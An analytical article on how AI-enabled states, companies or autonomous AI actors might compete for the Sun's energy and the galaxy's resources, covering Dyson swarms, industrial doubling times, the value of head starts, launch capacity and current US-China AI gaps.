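# Competition for the resources of space between AI-enabled actors: when an expansion would be contested

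## What the contest is over, and who could take part

Competition for the resources of space, a topic in AI governance and long-term strategy, concerns what happens when an actor with advanced AI sets out to claim the matter and energy of the solar system, then of other stars and galaxies, while others could try the same. An actor is a state, a company, a coalition, or an AI system that makes its own decisions and commands its own resources. If an AI works for someone, the actor is the party it works for. The cosmic commons is the matter and energy beyond Earth that nobody yet owns or controls. An expansion into it is contested when a rival takes, or could credibly take, a sizeable share of what the first actor wants, either by getting there first or by force. The main questions are whether such a contest is likely and whether a weaker actor that starts nearer to a target can beat a stronger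 one that starts further away.

### What there is to claim

The nearest prize is the Sun, which emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put humanity's energy use at roughly 0.01% of that sunlight. They calculate that solar farms in space that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turned a tenth of that into useful work, would increase the world's energy supply more than a billionfold.

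The standard design for collecting energy on this scale is a Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors orbiting a star. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, favour it over a solid shell because separate collectors are not under large internal forces and so can be thin mirrors made of ordinary material. A swarm also supplies energy from the first collector onwards, so an actor can benefit from it before it is finished.

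Beyond the Sun, *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) takes about 10¹⁰ of the Milky Way's stars as targets, while Sandberg's earlier paper with Armstrong counted 2.5 × 10¹¹. This 25-fold difference is small compared with the step up to the whole reachable universe, for which Sandberg gives a figure of 10²² stars. Most of those stars are remote because volume grows with the cube of distance, which puts about half of the volume within a given radius in the outermost fifth of that radius.

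A galaxy is reachable if something launched now could eventually arrive there. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, not even light sent now can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Sandberg puts this reachability horizon at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. Galaxies keep passing beyond it, so any actor that delays will have fewer galaxies within reach, even if it has no rivals.

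### Speed, energy and probes

Nothing travels faster than light, so a trip to the nearest stars takes years and a crossing of the galaxy takes about 100,000 years. News is subject to the same limit, so an observer ten light-years away would see the launch of a probe moving at 99% of light speed only 37 days before the probe arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this favours whoever goes first, since settlement can be under way before anyone is in a position to intercept it.

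The gamma factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), measures how close an object's speed v is to the speed of light c. Gamma is 1 at rest and grows without bound as v approaches c. An object of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², so the energy needed to accelerate it also grows without bound as it nears the speed of light. The table combines the kinetic energy formula with Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates of how far a probe can get from a single launch without refuelling.

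| Launch speed | γ | Energy per kilogram | Furthest reach | Bright galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 80% of c | 1.67 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ J | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
| 99% of c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion |

Going from half of light speed to 99% takes about 39 times as much energy per kilogram and brings about 36 times as many galaxies within reach. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give a rounder total of 10 billion reachable galaxies.) Launching one kilogram at 99% of light speed (bottom row) takes as much energy as present-day civilisation uses in roughly eight hours. The Sun emits enough to launch ten billion kilograms at that speed in about fourteen seconds. An actor with a Dyson swarm can therefore enter the contest using a tiny share of its energy, while one with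 only Earth's power supply can hardly enter it.

The launch takes few resources only because the cargo is small. A self-replicating probe builds copies of itself, and then industry, from material at its destination, so it needs to carry little more than instructions and a first set of tools. Armstrong and Sandberg take 30 grams as their working figure for the part that replicates. They reason by analogy with an acorn, which weighs one gram and contains what it takes to build an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a deliberately conservative design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

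A probe must slow down on arrival, and unless it can use magnetic fields or some other external help, it must carry fuel for braking, which adds greatly to its launch mass. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed with a fusion rocket requires a launch mass of about 15 tonnes. They regard rocket efficiency and the density of dust between galaxies as the weakest points of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond our own small group of galaxies would become problematic.

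Replicators are also a hazard to their owner. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned decades ago that unconstrained replicators could overrun the galaxy, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites the warning as a reason to expect any strategic AI to keep replication slow, controlled and auditable. That seems right for an actor with no competitors, but one with competitors falls further behind them with every precaution it takes.

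### Why actors with different goals would want the same things

An expansion needs only one willing party. Armstrong and Sandberg make this point in response to the old suggestion that advanced civilisations lose interest in growth. For nobody to expand, everyone able to do so would have to share the same reluctance, or someone would have to hold the rest back. They expect some groups to want the universe for its own sake, among them space enthusiasts, certain religious movements, and total utilitarians, who think a world is better the more happiness it contains. Criminal or oppressed groups would want to escape, and a probe launched fast enough towards the reachability horizon can pass beyond the reach of any pursuer. A cautious civilisation might spread out so that no single disaster or war could end it.

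Defensive motives matter most for whether an expansion meets a rival, because they can draw in actors who don't want the resources for themselves. A dominant group with no use for distant galaxies may still send what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes" to stop dissidents from settling there. Two civilisations that would both be content with an empty universe may each claim it because each fears what the other would do with the resources. The argument does not establish that the parties who want to expand will have the means to do so. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that as a civilisation's total energy grows, even small groups within it come closer to having enough for a launch of their own.

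Within the solar system, the main motive is power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which grew from a modest principality in the mid-1500s to an empire fifty times larger by 1900, partly because of better military technology, and still draws on that territory today. Similarly, they argue, a state or company that reached the solar system's resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent material one. It might come to dominate everyone else without using force, or even without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Latecomers would still have to launch everything from Earth, while the leader would already have factories in space. The Russian case is better evidence that such gains last than that they go unopposed, since Russia fought Sweden, the Ottoman Empire and others for much of that land.

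### What AI changes

In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humanity would have artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia". MacAskill and Moorhouse put the date within a human lifetime, through two linked accelerations.

The first is in research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, total effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of technical progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, once AI systems match human researchers, effort rises ten-million-fold in a decade, which on the same model would produce more than three hundred years of progress. They raise the requirement tenfold to allow for delays from experiments, laboratories and equipment, and still find a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

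That argument is harder to apply to space industry, because so much of the work is building hardware and testing whether it survives. The second acceleration therefore matters more here. Today, more machines produce more output only if there are people to operate them. If AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled labour, factories can build factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses on similar grounds that construction of a Dyson swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. One commenter replied that the gap between today's scattered work on space manufacturing and a self-replicating factory in deep space is like the gap between a medieval blacksmith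 and a gigafactory. That is a fair description of the present, but whether it counts against the dates depends on how far one accepts the acceleration.

AI also removes the need for a crew. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a ship carrying human couples and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes. A probe run by AI needs no life support, can wait out a voyage of a million years, and can make its own decisions when radio messages to the nearest adviser take years.

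For now, far fewer actors could take part than have a motive to, because everything still has to leave Earth by rocket. A November 2026 podcast from the research organisation Forethought discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. An actor could also begin a bid for the Sun without announcing it. Companies that put data centres in orbit for ordinary commercial reasons would already own some of the equipment that a larger claim requires. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* bases the case for orbital data centres on stronger, near-constant sunlight and on launch costs of about $100 per kilogram or less.

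### How the question has developed

The literature on this contest is small. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread from star to star and own whatever they reach first, and argued that selection would leave the fastest travellers at the frontier. Armstrong and Sandberg instead modelled one mass launch from a single solar system, which they showed would take about six hours of the Sun's output, but they assumed a civilisation acting as one. Sandberg's 2018 report set two groups from the same species against each other. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse treated the contest as a problem of near-term governance. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* divides it into successive contests for Earth, the Sun and the galaxy, and holds that the first two are decisive. The physics of expansion is much better developed than the strategy, and astrophysical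 models largely leave out rivals. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats the supply of resources as the only limit on how far probes spread, and the simulated agents in *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) share one set of goals and never compete.

### Four outcomes, and the questions that decide between them

If more than one actor wants the resources of space, four outcomes are possible. One actor may pre-empt the others by claiming each target before a rival can reach it. Rivals may race and keep what they reach first. They may fight over launch sites on Earth, collectors around the Sun or settled systems elsewhere. Or they may divide the resources by agreement. One outcome can follow another. For example, two powers might divide the solar system by treaty and then race for other stars.

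An expansion can be contested even if it ends in agreement. An actor certain of taking everything has little selfish reason to give up half, so a treaty is usually a sign that another actor had a credible chance of taking a share. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that robust international agreements, made well in advance, could replace an all-out grab as the default. They add that if exclusive grabs clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

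The outcome depends first on the size of the lead at launch. Before sending anything to other stars, an actor goes through a ramp-up, in which it multiplies its industry and energy supply. A one-year head start at the beginning of the ramp-up may be worth far more than one at the end. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule all others, and no other actor can contest its expansion.

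However, a lead matters only if rivals don't undo it. During the ramp-up, most rivals are still on the same planet as the leader, and they may be able to copy its methods, block its launches or attack its equipment.

A faster probe can make up for a later launch if its destination is far enough away. Suppose one actor sends probes at 90% of light speed and a second follows a year later at 95%. The first actor's probes arrive sooner at every star within about 17 light-years, and the second's arrive sooner everywhere beyond that, which includes almost all of the galaxy.

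Getting there first is worth little if an actor cannot hold its claim. Sandberg assumes that claims are inviolable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems are probably defence-dominant, meaning that an attacker would need far more resources to take one than the defender would need to hold it, though they know of no standard treatment of the question. If they are wrong, a strong actor that starts late can still take star systems from whoever got there first.

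## How a lead grows before anyone leaves the solar system

The ramp-up is a loop in which machines mine a small planet or an asteroid, factories turn the material into solar collectors, and the collectors power more mining. The value of a head start depends mostly on how quickly this loop runs.

### Taking Mercury apart

Later writers tend to start from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to mine Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. Robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space, where factories make it into large, thin mirrors. The mirrors orbit the Sun and concentrate its light on heat engines or solar cells, which beam power back to Mercury for more mining.

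The plan assumes that a third of the sunlight falling on a collector reaches Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used for reprocessing or wasted. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and it takes five years to turn each batch into collectors and place them in the right orbits. On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

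The same assumptions determine how fast the swarm grows. At Mercury's distance, sunlight carries about nine kilowatts per square metre, so a square kilometre of collectors delivers three gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts is used for launching. That lifts 33 kilograms a second. Half of this material is usable and the design needs 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so each square kilometre of collectors launches enough material in a year for about 134 more. That material takes five years to become working collectors. If the swarm grows steadily at a rate λ per year, then λ = 134e^(−5λ), because the collectors that start work today came from the smaller swarm of five years ago. This gives λ ≈ 0.98, or a doubling every eight and a half months. The paper's timetable implies nearly the same rate. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres takes about 55 doublings,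 and the timetable allows roughly 36 years for them, including the five years that the last batch spends in processing.

The five-year build time is not the doubling time, although Jordan Stone, who studies space governance and wrote *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, calls it "essentially the doubling time". If the two were equal, the plan would take about 276 years, and less than half of the mass would move in the last four years.

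A shorter build time makes growth much faster. The same equation gives a doubling every ten weeks if the build time is one year, and every twelve days if it is one month. Stone guesses that robots directed by advanced AI could turn asteroid rock into collectors in days or weeks. He adds that something scarcer than iron may limit the rate of growth, such as onboard computers or argon for ion thrusters.

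Stone also objects that the plan doesn't account for refining material or building infrastructure. He seems wrong about refining, since the plan sets aside 81 megajoules per kilogram for reprocessing and losses, more than steelmaking uses today. But he is right about infrastructure, because the calculation omits the mass of the factories and launchers and the time it takes to build them.

Heat is a bigger problem. Towards the end of the plan, a good part of the Sun's output goes to Mercury, which has to radiate it away. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay that tests the plan against basic thermodynamics, the surface would reach about 97,000 K if it received all of the Sun's power. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K, and Mercury's rock melts at around 2,000 K. If the surface has to stay cool enough for machinery to work, lifting the whole planet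 takes decades to millennia.

But a swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre is enough for iron half a millimetre thick, but they think a film of about a thousandth of a millimetre on stiff struts is more likely. The film for the entire swarm would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If the struts and other equipment bring the total to a hundredth, and half of the energy supplied goes into lifting the material, the work would take about 14 years with Mercury's surface at 2,000 K. Using asteroids is another way to avoid the heat problem, because many small bodies radiate heat more easily than one large one. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but that is still about seven times what the film requires.

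A heat limit would also change the value of a head start. Once a mine is as hot as its machinery can bear, its output stops doubling and it produces the same amount each year. A leader could keep growing exponentially only by opening new mines, and a rival might get to some of those sites first.

### How little the launch itself takes

The ramp-up takes decades in this plan, but the launch can take only hours. In Armstrong and Sandberg's most energy-intensive case with small replicators, an actor sends two 15-tonne fusion probes to every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed. Together the probes have less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass. Launching them takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, or six hours of a full swarm's output, which is less than the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity. If the replicating part weighs 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the same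 launch takes 11,400 years, so a short launch depends heavily on small payloads.

An actor can launch before its swarm is complete. The launch would take six hours with the full swarm's power, so a thousandth of the swarm could power it in 250 days. With a doubling time of eight months, the swarm reaches that size almost seven years before it is complete. A rival that follows the same path one year later will also be ready to launch one year later, however large the gap in power between the two. The extra power helps the leader in other ways, for example by letting it launch faster probes or try to stop the rival from launching.

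### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors grow along the same exponential curve, with doubling time T, and one starts Δ earlier. The leader is always Δ/T doublings ahead, so its industry stays 2^(Δ/T) times as large as the follower's, while the absolute gap keeps growing. The table gives the result for a head start of one year. The third column assumes that both actors keep growing until they have used up a common stock of resources, and that neither takes anything from the other.

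| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to follower | Leader's share of a common stock | Time from 1 km² to a full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% | 4.6 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 37 years |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 67% | 55 years |
| 5 years | 1.15 to 1 | 53% | 276 years |

A year's lead gives the leader almost all of the Sun's energy if industry doubles monthly, but only a modest advantage if it doubles every five years. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions (the second row), a follower who starts a year late still gets about a quarter of the Sun's energy, easily enough for its own launch.

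Starting with more equipment is equivalent to starting earlier. An actor that begins with 1,000 times as much industry as its rival is about ten doublings ahead. That equals a head start of less than seven years if industry doubles every eight months, and only ten months if it doubles every month.

A follower that grows faster can cancel either advantage. Suppose the leader has a one-year head start and doubles every eight months, while the follower doubles every six. They are the same size four years after the leader began, when each has doubled six times, and after that the follower is ahead. A ramp-up that lasts decades leaves a lot of time for this to happen. To stay ahead, the leader would need a lasting technical advantage as well as an early start.

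Estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure for robot factories that use today's physical technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reports that a stripped-down solar power system designed by Binder could double within weeks if robot labour were abundant. That result covers only the energy supply, and the robots and chips may well take longer to multiply.

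All of these figures describe an economy that already specialises in growth. In a companion essay, *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, Binder models how today's economy would get there. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so energy production takes about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. During the first doubling, a one-year head start gives an advantage of only 19%. If the doubling time later fell to a month and the follower were still a year behind, the advantage would grow to 4,096 to 1 without either actor doing anything differently.

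### When growth keeps accelerating

Davidson studies this kind of acceleration in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can replace workers, extra output can buy extra labour, which produces still more output. Davidson models an economy's size at time t as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

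Two economies that start with 60% and 40% of output keep those shares if both grow exponentially at the same rate. Under Davidson's equation, the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller by the time its own output has grown tenfold, and 51 times the size by the time its output has grown a hundredfold. The equation also predicts infinite output at a finite date, so it can hold only until growth reaches some physical limit. A head start matters more as that date approaches. If two actors follow the same curve a year apart, the leader is 10% larger than the follower when the leader is ten years from its predicted date of infinite output, and 13 times as large when it is one month away. A lead could therefore look harmless for most of the growth period and become decisive within the last year.

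Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. He also considers several reasons why the largest economy might not widen its lead even if growth does speed up that much.

Trade is one of them, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. A country with a quarter of world output, such as the United States, would fall behind if everyone else traded together. To stay ahead, it would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

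No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third for a while. Davidson doubts that this would deter a determined leader if output doubled every year or faster, because the leader would quickly make up the loss. Precedent might also deter a group from pulling ahead. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong national government could hold the winning group together.

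Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy leaders' discoveries, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model with training techniques developed by American companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country, so its AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, and most of the new robots would then be made abroad too. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

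A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the important secrets and no human spy can get hired to learn them. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a sizeable head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This secrecy protects designs better than products, since anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. But an actor in the middle of a ramp-up would have little reason to sell its collectors orbiting the Sun or export its best equipment, so copying should be harder in space than in Davidson's national economies.

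Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps a monopoly on the best AI for nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would finish with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But he originally expected capital to take a year to double just after human-level AI arrived. At that rate, the company would take almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, and its monopoly would have ended long before then. He now thinks a company's chances are better, because rapid progress in AI software might come first and shorten the doubling time.

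### When both draw on one finite stock

If resources are unlimited, a follower can always catch up once the leader slows down, but if they are finite, the leader already owns most of them by then. Davidson treats this as a second route to dominance, and it is how the temporary lead that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would become permanent.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system. The answer depends partly on how growth rates change. If two actors start at 60 and 40 and grow exponentially at the same rate, they also divide the solar system's resources 60 to 40. If they instead follow Davidson's accelerating growth curve, and the resources are a hundred times their combined starting size, the leader gets nearly 99%. The leader needs no force or special advantage in space, provided it keeps growing and the other actor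 tolerates the result.

Around the Sun, light is scarcer than metal. Thin collectors need so little material that an actor shut out of Mercury could build them from asteroids. But two collectors cannot use the same sunlight, and the one closer to the Sun gets it.

Stone argues that this makes a stable division of the Sun hard to sustain. Any actor can shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The rival can respond by moving closer still, and this can continue until the collectors melt or cooling them takes too many resources. Moving inwards also saves material, because a swarm at a quarter of Mercury's distance needs only a sixteenth of the area required at Mercury's distance to catch all of the Sun's light. However, a black sheet facing the Sun there would settle at about 1,060 K, compared with 530 K at Mercury's distance.

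Stone concludes that the actor with the best design may end up with everything. If so, shading weakens the advantage of starting first. A leader that has surrounded the sun with collectors at Mercury's distance could lose its light to a latecomer with fewer but more heat-resistant collectors closer to the sun. To prevent this, the leader would have to occupy the inner orbits as well, or be ready to destroy anything that appears there.

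### Stone's contest for the Sun

Stone combines these ideas in the second stage of his three-stage model, the contest for the Sun. An actor that wins one stage can prevent the next, so the second stage begins only if advanced AI and self-replicating industry arrive before anyone dominates Earth.

His essay says a thousandth of a full swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as Earth. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one third, a swarm of that size would deliver 1.3 × 10²³ watts. That is about 7 billion times what humanity uses today, ten times the essay's figure. It is also about 700,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so no amount of solar power on the ground could match it.

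The essay also estimates that a first mover with a small head start would have about five times as much energy as the second mover after roughly 36 years. With an eight-month doubling time, a fivefold lead corresponds to a head start of about a year and a half, while a one-year head start gives a lead of 2.8 to 1. The ratio stays much the same once the early construction cycles have smoothed out, but the absolute gap keeps growing and becomes large enough to be dangerous only near the end of the 36 years. Stone suggests that the leader could then destroy its rival with lasers or projectiles.

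The cost of catching up rises quickly. According to the essay, the first mover's collector area is about 80 times its initial size after four years of the feedback loop, and about 150 times after five. If the first mover initially spent $500 million, a rival would have to spend $40 billion to draw level after four years. These multiples imply a doubling time of about eight months, which agrees with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan but contradicts Stone's own remark about a five-year doubling time. If the doubling time were five years, the rival would need only 1.7 times the original investment after four years and 2 times after five.

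The multiples apply only once the loop is running. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the first batch of collectors produces nothing for five years, so a rival that acts early in that period has to match little more than the original square kilometre and the material already being processed. A rival that cares more about making its own launch than about catching up can do so with a far smaller swarm than the leader's, provided the leader doesn't interfere.

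### Objections to the model

In reply to the essay, Davidson argued that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone builds much in space, because there is room for many doublings here and accelerating growth could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. Humanity's energy use equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could in principle grow 10,000-fold on this planet, though waste heat and the need for land would stop it well short of that. On Davidson's curve, a 60–40 split becomes 98–2 by the time the leader has grown only a hundredfold. His objection is strong if growth accelerates as he describes. If growth is merely exponential, the actors arrive in space with the same shares they had on Earth, and the second stage matters as much as Stone says. Stone accepts that the second stage might not matter much, but adds that Earth's growth will eventually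 slow, and that an actor that started early in space could then overtake those who stayed behind.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI and comments as kokotajlod, objects that a gap of a year would never open, because he expects every actor that can build self-replicating industry to start at once, on Earth as well as in space. He assumes a much shorter doubling time than Stone does. At one doubling a month, ignoring the problem of heat, an initial colony of a billion kilograms would take about four years to grow by the 14 orders of magnitude needed to match Mercury's mass. A year's delay would then be decisive, and everyone with the technology would know it. Kokotajlo compares waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

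Stone answers that the gap could come from a difference in strategy. A weaker country might put everything into solar power in space while the leading economy was still building factories on Earth. This could work if the weaker country already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were too busy struggling to survive, or if it was willing to spend far more than they would consider. Stone also thinks the country might conceal the early stages.

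Kokotajlo's argument works well for gaps that an actor could close by deciding to, but less well for gaps in ability. Knowing that a year is decisive doesn't help an actor whose AI or robots are a year behind, and with a doubling time of one month, even a three-month delay leaves it at an eighth of the leader's size. A shorter doubling time gives rivals a stronger reason to start together, but also makes it harder for them to start close enough together. With a doubling time of eight months, the same delay leaves the follower only about a quarter smaller than the leader, and Kokotajlo's prediction of a close race looks much more likely to hold.

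The remaining objection is that the technology is far from ready. Armstrong and Sandberg say a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost. But their plan needs a fully automated version, and their 31-year timeline starts only when its first square kilometre of panels is working. Epoch AI notes that almost nobody has estimated how long even very capable AI would need to develop a Dyson swarm or a self-replicating probe. It knows of only one public attempt at this kind of estimate, Binder's work on solar power, and proposes similar estimates for other technologies, with explicit assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.

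Development time affects the dates in Stone's model, but differences in development time between actors matter more for who wins. If one actor needs ten years to build its first self-replicating factory and another needs eleven, the second begins its ramp-up a year after the first, even if both decided to compete on the same day.

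## Whether rivals on Earth could respond in time

A head start settles the contest only if nobody catches up with the leader or interrupts it. To do either, a rival needs AI and access to space not too far behind the leader's. It also has to notice what the leader is doing and act before the leader's industry is too large to stop.

### How far behind the nearest rivals are

Every frontier AI model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. A state with enough chips but no AI developer of its own therefore need not be far behind.

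Other measures of the gap vary widely. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the British and US governments tested hacking ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire calls Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. Percentages depend heavily on the difficulty of the test, since models that do equally well on easy tasks can score very differently on hard ones. A ramp-up would also depend on designing factories and running robots, which a hacking test doesn't measure, and China has the world's largest manufacturing industry.

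The gap in computing hardware is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia. Huawei is most short of advanced memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

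The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a sevenfold gap amounts to a little over two years of growth, yet Chinese models trail by much less than that. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) suggests that this may be partly because some Chinese capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power.

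The leader may partly control the size of its own lead by restricting its rivals' access to computing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could reach nine months under the current restrictions. An actor that planned a ramp-up would have a strong reason to tighten such restrictions first.

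There are many potential rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones. The three American developers are also rivals to one another, so even if the US government restrained Chinese developers, it could still face a contest between American companies.

### Who can reach space

Access to space is far more unequal. The table's counts of orbital launches in 2025 come from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. Its figures for the payload mass belonging to each country come from an analysis by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, reported by Aviation Week.

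| Country | Orbital launches | Payload mass (tons) | Share of the three countries' mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 2,921 | 88% |
| China | 93 | 338 | 10% |
| Russia | 17 | 67 | 2% |

China made about half as many launches as the United States but put only a ninth as much mass into orbit. SpaceX accounts for most of the difference. It made about half of the world's launches, and Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, puts its share of annual mass to orbit at 84% as of July 2025. About three quarters of SpaceX's flights carried its own Starlink communications satellites, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). The next largest launcher was CASC, a Chinese state company, with 68 launches.

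SpaceX would lose most of its advantage if the first equipment were light and highly capable, but heavy equipment would exclude almost everyone else for years. Armstrong and Sandberg's ramp-up starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. If these weigh as much per square metre as the collectors in their design, they would total 3,900 tonnes, not counting robots, launchers or factories. At 2025 rates, the United States would need 16 months to lift that much into Earth orbit, and China would need 11.5 years. If the panels weigh a hundredth as much, China could lift them in six weeks. Sending them on to Mercury would require far more mass in orbit in both cases.

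Companies are already preparing some components of a larger bid. Stone points to Google's Project Suncatcher, which aims to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and to Elon Musk's talk of thousands of solar-powered AI satellites. Musk's SpaceX also owns Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data centre in the world. Huawei's new site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. SpaceX thus has its own rockets, satellites and AI computing, while most frontier AI developers would have to buy launches from another company.

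NASA has a concept for a base near the Moon's south pole, and China and Russia are working together on an International Lunar Research Station. Two start-ups, Karman+ and AstroForge, have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. None of these projects is close to industry that can copy itself, but the countries and companies behind them would have equipment and staff in place if AI made such industry possible.

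### What today's gaps would mean in a ramp-up

Suppose a follower starts its ramp-up as many months late as it is behind in AI. The table gives the follower's final share of the Sun's light, again assuming that both grow at the same rate and neither interferes with the other.

| Follower's delay | Industry doubles every month | Every 8 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (recent open-weight average) | 6% | 41% | 44% |
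| 7 months (Chinese average since 2023) | 0.8% | 35% | 40% |
| 14 months (largest Chinese gap) | 0.006% | 23% | 31% |

Today's gaps in AI would produce a close contest if doubling times were eight months or more, but would leave the follower with very little if the doubling time were one month.

The assumption of equal delays could be wrong in either direction. A leader might keep its best model to itself, and comparisons of released models would then understate its lead. Or it might lose months to permits, political opposition or failed hardware while a follower with more factories started sooner. A seven-month lead in AI is short compared with the time large space projects usually take, so it may not produce a lead in space unless AI shortens those projects drastically.

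### Whether anyone would notice

Stone thinks an actor might gain time by concealing the early stages. The collectors would be very thin, so a telescope on Earth could miss them if they were edge-on. An actor could also work on the far side of the Sun, or keep its collectors close to an asteroid and claim that they powered a mine. Stone gives concealment only about a 20% chance of success, and adds that it wouldn't work for long.

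Collectors are hard to hide by turning them edge-on to Earth, because they have to face the Sun. Seen from an asteroid two and a half times as far from the Sun as Earth is, the Sun and Earth are never more than 24 degrees apart, so a collector there that faces the Sun almost faces Earth too. Turning it edge-on to Earth would reduce its power by at least 60%. A collector that faces the Sun from inside Earth's orbit appears edge-on to Earth only briefly as it orbits. A collector behind the Sun is hidden from Earth, but a telescope elsewhere in the solar system could see it.

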